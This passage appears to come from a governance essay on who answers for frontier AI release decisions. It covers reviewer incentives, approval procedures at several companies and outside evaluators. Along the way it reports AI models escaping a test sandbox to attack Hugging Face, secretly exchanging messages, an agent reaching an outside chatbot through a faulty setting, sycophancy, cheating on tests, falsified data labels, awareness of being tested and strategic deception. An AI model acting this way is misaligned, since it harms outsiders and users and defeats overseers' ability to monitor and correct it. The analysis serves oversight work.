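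Let q be the probability that each reviewer stays silent. Someone who speaks gets b − c. Someone who stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If all reviewers behave alike, the two options must be equally good, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and therefore:

- each reviewer stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1));
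- all of them stay silent with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the burden of reporting (c) is a fifth of the benefit (b), a lone reviewer always speaks up, because the benefit is greater. Two reviewers both stay silent with probability 0.04, five with probability of about 0.13, and ten with about 0.17. The probability never exceeds 0.2, however many more join. Real groups may do better. In the seizure experiment, the chance that at least one person would help hardly changed with group size.

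Silence becomes more likely if the company sometimes ignores reports. If the executive acts on only half of the reported flaws, the expected benefit of reporting is halved, and the chance that all five reviewers stay silent rises from 0.13 to 0.32. If she acts on fewer than one in five reports, even a lone reviewer has no reason to speak.

Sharing the burden of following up a report does not solve the problem. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) studies a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which several people can volunteer anonymously, but only one of them has to take on the burden of acting. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group.

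The game also has n other equilibria, in each of which one person speaks and the rest rely on her. These are much better for everyone except perhaps the speaker, but as Diekmann (1993) observed, groups usually cannot reach them without coordination. A company could coordinate its reviewers by naming in advance who must report each kind of flaw. It could also require every reviewer to state in writing whether she found a flaw, so that anyone who wanted to keep quiet about one would have to lie.

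Reviewers left to themselves may settle on the wrong person to speak up. They rarely have the same amount to lose, since a government laboratory risks little by annoying a company, while a small firm may depend on that company for income. If one reviewer would lose 0.1b by speaking and the other 0.4b, then in the equilibrium where both sometimes speak, each stays silent just often enough to make the other indifferent between speaking and staying silent. The reviewer with less to lose therefore stays silent 40% of the time, and the one with more to lose only 10%. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, examined which single volunteer tends to emerge as people adjust to one another over time, and found that it need not be the one who loses least by volunteering.

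The assumption that everyone knows of the flaw is even less realistic, because confidentiality agreements often prevent testers from learning what others found. This uncertainty can give a tester more reason to speak. Suppose one of five testers has found a flaw and thinks that each of the others had an independent 30% chance of finding it. The chance that none of them did is 0.7^4, or about 0.24. Speaking is then worth at least 0.24b to her, more than the 0.2b she loses by speaking, so she should speak even if she is sure that anyone else who found the flaw would report it.

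If the groups use similar methods, however, her finding the flaw suggests that the others found it too. In the example where each group finds half of the detectable flaws, the chance that only she found it is about 0.06. By the same algebra as before, each tester who finds a flaw now keeps quiet about a third of the time, and the share of all flaws that anyone reports falls from 58% to 52%. Similar methods are therefore harmful both because testers miss the same flaws and because they rely on each other to report the ones they find.

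### When nobody is responsible

So far, at least one person has always had some responsibility for the outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can produce a bad outcome for which no member is responsible, which they call a responsibility void. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct helped cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to do so. A void occurs when nobody meets all three conditions.

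The best-known candidate comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) illustrates it with a hiring committee, and the same could happen in a safety review. Three reviewers must decide whether a model's biology safeguards, hacking safeguards and monitoring are adequate, and the company releases the model if a majority approves each safeguard. The first reviewer rejects only the biology safeguards, the second only the hacking safeguards, and the third only the monitoring. Each reviewer thinks the model is unsafe to release, but every safeguard passes by two votes to one, so the company releases it.

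Pettit concludes that in such a case no individual is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted against all three safeguards, which would have made a release less likely, so all three members are responsible. A responsibility void remains only if such tactical voting is morally impermissible. They think it is usually acceptable on committees, but a safety tester who did it would be falsifying findings. Pettit's void is therefore harder to dismiss in a safety review than in a hiring decision. A simple remedy is to also ask each reviewer whether the company should release the model, and to base the decision on those answers.

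Duijf and Van De Putte found that some procedures can produce voids even if tactical voting is acceptable. They proved that this cannot happen if the rule is monotonic, which here means that meeting an additional safety criterion never turns an approval into a refusal. Most sensible release rules have this property, but a rule that depends on whether two tests agree does not.

Voids can also arise from justified mistakes. Suppose each of five testing groups has good reason to be certain that another group is checking for hacking, but none is. None could have known that its choice of tests mattered, so by the three conditions none is responsible for the gap. Braham and van Hees once thought such cases too peculiar to worry about, but later conceded that this was unconvincing outside committees. The case is plausible here because companies divide testing among groups that may never meet. A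 written list of who tests what would make the mistake much harder to justify.

Braham and van Hees also proved a theorem about decisions with at least three possible outcomes, such as a public release, a release to vetted customers and a delay. Unless one person, whom they call a dictator, can impose any of these outcomes whatever the others do, the procedure must allow either voids or fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. An executive whose advisers have no veto is a dictator, but she stops being one as soon as somebody else can block a release. Even with a dictator, a void can still arise if she makes a justified mistake.

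Fragmentation is often harmless, and Braham and van Hees prefer it to voids. Suppose a three-member committee splits evenly among the three options and the chair, who wants a public release, breaks the tie. The member who voted for vetted customers only is responsible for the model leaving the company, since she could have voted for a delay, but she is not responsible for its release to the public. If criminals among the vetted customers attack the hospital, she shares responsibility for giving them the model. If the attackers could have obtained it only through the public release, the chair bears much more responsibility than she does. Outsiders could not distinguish her responsibility from the chair's if they knew only that the committee had approved the launch.

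## Who approves a release inside the companies

In the hospital case, the chief executive received the fifth group's letter herself and decided alone. At a real company, the letter would probably go through several people first. Most leading companies describe this route, in varying detail, in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these documents and identifies nine elements. One is accountability, meaning plans for people inside and outside a company to check that it follows its own policy. The plans vary widely, especially on whether anyone can overrule the chief executive.

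### How a warning would reach OpenAI's chief executive

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who approves a release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, refers readers to the same appendix. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model may be capable of severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards should prevent it and how well those safeguards work. Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework sets lower limits of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

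Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It may also ask outside experts for their opinions, which become part of the evidence. The fifth group's letter would probably reach the Safety Advisory Group this way, either whole or as a paragraph in a report by OpenAI's staff.

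The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and can reject the group's recommendation. He can also decide without hearing from the group. OpenAI explains that this prevents the group from being able to "filibuster", or block a release by failing to reach a view. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say on what the group recommends. The recommendation could therefore be the opinion of one person whom the chief executive chose and can replace.

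In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the company's safety group. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to early June. The change would give the group a veto without reducing the chief executive's responsibility for a release. But the blame experiments suggest that the public would judge him more leniently if the group had formally approved the launch. The group might also rarely use its veto while its members depended on him for reappointment.

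OpenAI could instead leave the decision with the chief executive but require him to send the board a written response to the group's objections before launch. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, lets employees request a summary of its recommendation, and promises to publish the reasoning behind major deployments. It does not promise to tell the public when the chief executive has rejected the group's advice.

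OpenAI's framework allows a limited version of the excuse that someone else would have released such a model anyway. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions make the excuse harder to abuse because the executive has to use it openly and with evidence, but the company itself judges whether the conditions are met.

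OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds little about individuals. It makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, for complying with the European code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. A regulator can therefore tell which company to contact, but not whom to question there.

### The committee that can stop a launch

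The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The committee's powers became more definite in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, these mean that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns, in safety and security decisions. The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release.

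The committee has used this authority at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had "formally requested a delay" on two occasions. He said that requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is unusually direct evidence that people other than executives have delayed releases at a leading company. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. It also doesn't know whether the committee has ever insisted on a delay that Altman opposed, which would be a better test of its power.

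Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up with its work. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff to help supervise the company. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so these directors are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but ten months later it had not done so. The committee's right of approval covers only safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as such.

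The committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, but it also has to find out when something is wrong. OpenAI had a serious incident in 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone told the committee in time.

### Decisions before the release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts earlier warnings. Models that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". A week later the models crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing after three days. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

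None of this involved a release decision. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The staff who chose to continue the test exposed outsiders to harm without reaching the step where the chief executive had to accept a risk on the record. An approval process that begins with a finished model therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous decisions.

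OpenAI's newer rules start earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

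The move to internal use may deserve as much attention as the launch. At that point a model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before launch, staff run further tests and review the alarms the model set off during internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. Because this testing follows internal use, the chief executive's advisers can compare a tester's warning with months of ordinary use. But by then many employees depend on the model and may be impatient with a tester who wants to wait a month.

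OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind that nuclear and aviation companies use. A safety case would help establish who knew what, because its writers must state their assumptions before anything goes wrong.

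It also matters who prepares the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company denied this and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Constantin concluded that no single team still had an overview, but she did not ask OpenAI for comment before publishing.

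The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team, but for accountability it matters more whether one person must assess the risks together. Cybersecurity specialists might judge a model's hacking ability manageable, and another group might judge its ability to act alone manageable, even though the combination is dangerous. If Jain has to sign an assessment of the whole model, responsibility could be as clear under the new arrangement as under the old one. But if each specialist reports on only one subject, it may be nobody's job to notice the combination.

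Advisers also need a standard to apply. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a model would need at Critical, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. It promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier without updating the framework, and that it was improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI listed safeguards for Astra, including isolated testing and closer monitoring, and they may have been good. But without a standard set in advance, neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board could easily show that the chief executive had approved inadequate safeguards.

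### Four other approval paths

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide together whether to release it. If both must agree, either can prevent a release. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions, interpreting the policy and telling the board about serious breaches. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is harder to replace than a member of OpenAI's advisory group, but he also has a great deal to gain from the company's success.

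For models that needed stronger safeguards, version 2 required the two to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, along with the reports and any internal or external feedback. Anthropic set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could see the advice and object, but they had no vote on the release. Their influence came through the directors they chose, who could dismiss the chief executive.

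Anthropic has since issued version 3.0 of the policy. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a commitment to outside audits but criticises it for retreating from its promise to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A conditional promise lets a chief executive point to her competitors instead of having to explain why she went ahead, as she would under a firm promise.

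Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to follow. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three councils as examples, two in Google DeepMind and one in Google. The company has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, but the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended appointing an executive risk officer. Such a body may exist without public knowledge, but if a Google DeepMind model caused harm, outsiders would not know whether a council had approved its release or executives had ignored the council.

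Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields where needed. A leadership team, whose members the framework does not name, then approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. xAI planned in 2025 to appoint a "risk owner" for each major type of risk, which resembles Thompson's idea of overseers with defined jobs. However, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a deployment decision. Without one, nobody would be obliged to act on a risk owner's correct report that a model was too dangerous.

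| Company and date of rules | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | Grades for framework and governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | C+ and C |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Staff, with internal and outside feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, indirectly | B− and B |
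| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not specified | "Appropriate" governance bodies | Unclear | C and C− |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | C− and D+ |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | D and F |

The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's panel in summer 2026, so they reflect later versions of some frameworks. Neither grade measures only decision authority, since the first also covers how a company identifies and treats risks, and the second covers its legal structure and protection for whistleblowers. Unlike the other four companies, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so its low marks may partly reflect secrecy, though a company that keeps its approval rules secret is also harder to hold to account.

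### The Deployment Safety Board

A company may not follow its own rules for approving releases. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before their release. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 with an unreleased form of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

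The Deployment Safety Board formally had a veto, unlike any of the five groups in the hospital case. But Microsoft had the model and the users, so it could start a test without asking the board. A veto works only if the people who operate the model refuse to proceed without written approval, or if the software stops them from proceeding without it. The India test also shows why the approval process has to cover small launches. Staff may not think of a limited trial as a release, even though the participants are outside the company and can be harmed.

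Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that he told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence, she found that the board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that the independent directors learned of the India test from an employee in a corridor, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

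Toner voted to dismiss Altman a year later, so she is not a neutral witness, and a busy executive can honestly misremember which features a committee has approved. Either way, on her account, the directors were about to rely on a safety review that had not happened for two of the three features. They could have approved the release in good faith and later cited the joint board in their defense, and the joint board could have replied that nobody had asked it. Toner prevented this by asking for the document. A rule that directors must see the signed approval, rather than rely on the word of the person who wants to launch, would make this check routine.

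### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, despite concerns raised in a review. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them excessively, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025).

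The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its standard launch tests measured flattery, and the expert testers had not identified it as the problem either, with several more worried about changes in tone and style.

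OpenAI describes its hands-on testers as internal experts, so they seem to have been staff, and the case is evidence about internal advice rather than outside consultation. An outside tester with the same vague worry would probably have had even less influence. Advisers often notice a problem before they can measure it, so a company that accepts only measured problems as reasons to delay can consult experts extensively and still ignore most of their expertise.

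The Safety Advisory Group may have had no part in the decision. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published the current Preparedness Framework, which applies to changes that could plausibly bring a model to a new threshold for biological, chemical, cyber or self-improvement risks. A personality change normally would not. But a model that flatters its users may harm vulnerable people even if it poses none of those risks. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides. After the update, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence for them is judgement instead of measurements.

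OpenAI's explanation is also a good example of answerability, since the company admitted that testers had expressed doubts and explained why it had overruled them. But it used "we" when describing the decision and did not identify who had made it.

### Two decisions to hold back

Companies also sometimes hold back a model when no outsider forces them to. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, to let them find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 per run. A general release would have given criminals the same ability before software makers had time to respond.

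A chief executive who can offer a model to a few vetted users may find it easier to act on a warning, because she doesn't have to give up all the revenue or tell her staff that their work was wasted. For the same reason, the case provides little evidence of what would happen if advisers recommended cancelling a release completely. Restraint also brought Anthropic some benefits, including publicity for the model's abilities and close relations with important customers.

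In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public after its internal process judged the model safe enough. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension, citing national security. A company that had just shown restraint still made a decision that better-placed outsiders thought too risky, although the government's intervention does not prove that Anthropic was wrong.

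On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search exercise exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

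This response was quicker than the one to the Hugging Face incident, although the problem was much smaller. Responders had seen suspicious activity in June and let the test continue, whereas a few messages to a chatbot in September led to an eleven-day pause. OpenAI had meanwhile said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the July incident had added urgency to its containment work, and it had already paused some training for two weeks that summer. Embarrassment and public attention may have prompted caution that the earlier rules had not.

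OpenAI also now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs include no way to stop. Whoever has authority to stop a job no longer needs the cooperation of the people running it, which solves the practical problem the Deployment Safety Board had in India, at least for research inside OpenAI. But someone still has to decide that a few strange messages justify eleven days without training, and a chief executive who calls a pause can usually also end it.

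### The four checks inside the company

OpenAI has published the clearest rule on who can stop a release. Its board committee can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's two-person rule offered a different kind of protection, because the second person took part in every major decision instead of waiting for a report. Its weakness was that both people ran the company. OpenAI's committee is more independent of the business but probably knows less about it. A company could make a board committee both independent and well informed by giving it its own technical staff, as Not For Private Gain in effect recommends for OpenAI.

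The duty to give reasons falls mostly on the people with the least power. At OpenAI, staff must document the risks, and the Safety Advisory Group must give leadership its reasons. The chief executive receives all these explanations, but he has to explain himself to the board only if it asks. He has to explain himself to the public after the launch, in a document that the company may redact.

Hugging Face bore the first consequences of OpenAI's hacking test, much as the hospital did in the invented case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for corrective action when an employee's report of a breach proves correct. But an executive who considers a warning, accepts the risk and turns out to be wrong has not breached the framework, because accepting risks is part of his job. Any consequences for him would have to come from the board, a court or a regulator.

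Outsiders rarely see the advice. Former employees and journalists revealed the India test, and Kolter described the two delays because he was testifying in a lawsuit between other people. OpenAI gave its GPT-4o explanation voluntarily, after users had complained. Any OpenAI employee can now propose disclosing a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced the assessors who have evaluated OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company since November 2026. An employee who knows that the chief executive overruled a warning still can't be sure the public will hear of it, because an overruled warning is not an incident until something goes wrong.

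## External red teams and independent evaluators

Unlike an employee who sees the chief executive overrule a warning, outside testers may never learn what the company did with their findings. The contract they signed before testing also largely determines what they can tell anyone else.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Independent organisations use their own methods to evaluate abilities such as hacking or deception. Other outsiders review OpenAI's methods, an arrangement OpenAI prefers when an experiment needs more infrastructure and expertise than most outside organisations have. Subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field and answer surveys about it. Before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel invented biological scenarios, tried them on a version of the model that answers any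 request, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice. OpenAI reported the exercise in both system cards, but filling in a survey about a few scenarios hardly gives an expert enough basis to support or oppose a release.

### Choosing and paying the testers

OpenAI decides whom to invite to test its models and offers to pay everyone it invites with money, free use of the models, or both. It says that payment never depends on the results, but the hope of another contract may still influence a tester.

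According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Access can create dependence, as payment can. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists since March 2023, it produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can test an American company's model without permission once the public can use it, but by then the company has already decided to release it.

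### What the contract allows

OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company has published excerpts from its contracts. Under one excerpt, testers may publish non-commercial research only if OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. Their findings and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit the company's grounds for refusing approval.

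The same excerpt treats unreleased versions of a model as non-public even after another version has gone on sale. If a tester finds dangerous behaviour in an early version and the company later says it has fixed the problem, the tester cannot publish the original results without approval, so outsiders cannot compare them with the company's account.

Another excerpt gives testers more freedom. Most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on the released version of a model without approval. A tester could therefore repeat an experiment after the launch, too late to affect the release decision but perhaps soon enough to warn users. Testers may also disclose information when a court orders it, although they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The hospital's lawyers might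 obtain the fifth group's letter this way if they knew it existed.

OpenAI does approve publications, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Outsiders cannot tell how many others it has refused or altered. In September 2026 it also published principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix problems before the findings come out. This delay is sensible when a report describes a way past a model's safeguards, since criminals could use it. But unless the company also has to postpone the launch, the delay leaves people using the model without knowing about the problems.

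### Three days with Astra

In April 2025 METR complained that it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3 model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had tested o3 more quickly than the earlier o1 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. METR had also noticed o3's tendency to manipulate tests in its favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. Both accounts can be true, since assessors can receive those versions without having enough time to study them.

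Haste can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's work on GPT-5.4. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they would take a person. Its first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours without those successes.

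Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to read records of the models' reasoning during OpenAI evaluations, which is an important improvement in access. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, and scheming is hard to judge from actions alone.

Evaluators with more access have not necessarily had more time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's record of its past assessments. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

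Testers can also refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model. A refusal protects a tester from seeming to endorse a model on too little evidence, but it does not oblige the company to delay the release.

### What happens when a tester objects

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 thanked the outside experts who had tested the model and said that taking part was not an endorsement of the company's deployment plans or policies. The disclaimer was fair to the testers, who had no vote on those plans. However, readers could not tell from it how many testers had objected, because it applied equally to those who thought the release reckless and those who thought it safe.

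Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of the model, either internally or externally. Apollo had found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic wrote that its own tests had found similar problems, that they came at least partly from the early version's extreme readiness to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely corrected this before release.

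This is close to what the fifth group in the hospital case lacked. The public could read the objection and the company's answer together, and Anthropic could not claim it hadn't known about the problem. But Apollo's record lists an assessment of the early version only, so Anthropic seems to have judged for itself whether its changes resolved the objection. A second test by Apollo, on the released version, would have been better evidence of this than the company's assurance.

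OpenAI replied more fully to its advisers on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. The company had retrained the model as an attacker might, to estimate how dangerous it could become, and asked outsiders to criticise the method over several weeks. Their feedback changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

OpenAI's response to the recommendations comes closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than most testing does, because the company explained itself to people who could judge the explanation. But OpenAI responded voluntarily, and the recommendations concerned how to measure the risk, which is easier for a company to change than a launch date. Without such a response, there may be no one responsible for acting on a finding. Tech Policy Press wrote about a later OpenAI challenge, which invited outsiders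 to look for flaws such as deception and cheating on tests, that finding these flaws does not settle who has to mitigate the risks.

### Reviewing the company's own arguments

Tests of a finished model, like approval processes that begin with one, don't cover what happens before the model is finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

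Some evaluators have therefore begun to examine companies as well as models. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions and answered follow-up questions. Both the company's report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

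This kind of exchange can improve a report while hiding how weak the first draft was. METR has since addressed this by reviewing successive versions separately. In March 2026, it published its assessment of the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a second review of a revised version (METR, 2026). Two months later, it did the same for Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. This time, METR advised readers to use its original review, which had found the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion (METR, 2026).

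That evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the model's release.

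METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but publicly rejected its reasoning, so its review was more than an endorsement. But METR published the review in May, three months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which was too late to affect that launch. It could still influence the next report and perhaps the next launch. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether the company was right to leave that evidence out of the public report.

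METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered four companies at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. The exercise is meant to recur at intervals regardless of launch dates, so a company cannot shorten it by bringing a release forward, but it also need not produce advice before any particular release.

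### Assessors inside the companies

The Hugging Face incident made deeper access for outside evaluators a public issue. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

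Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or attackers, so evaluators should see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it. It announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun working with this access. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

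A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms of METR's work. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

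A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each with a narrower task.

| Assessor | Subject | Team or duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
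| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Not stated | Findings after redaction |
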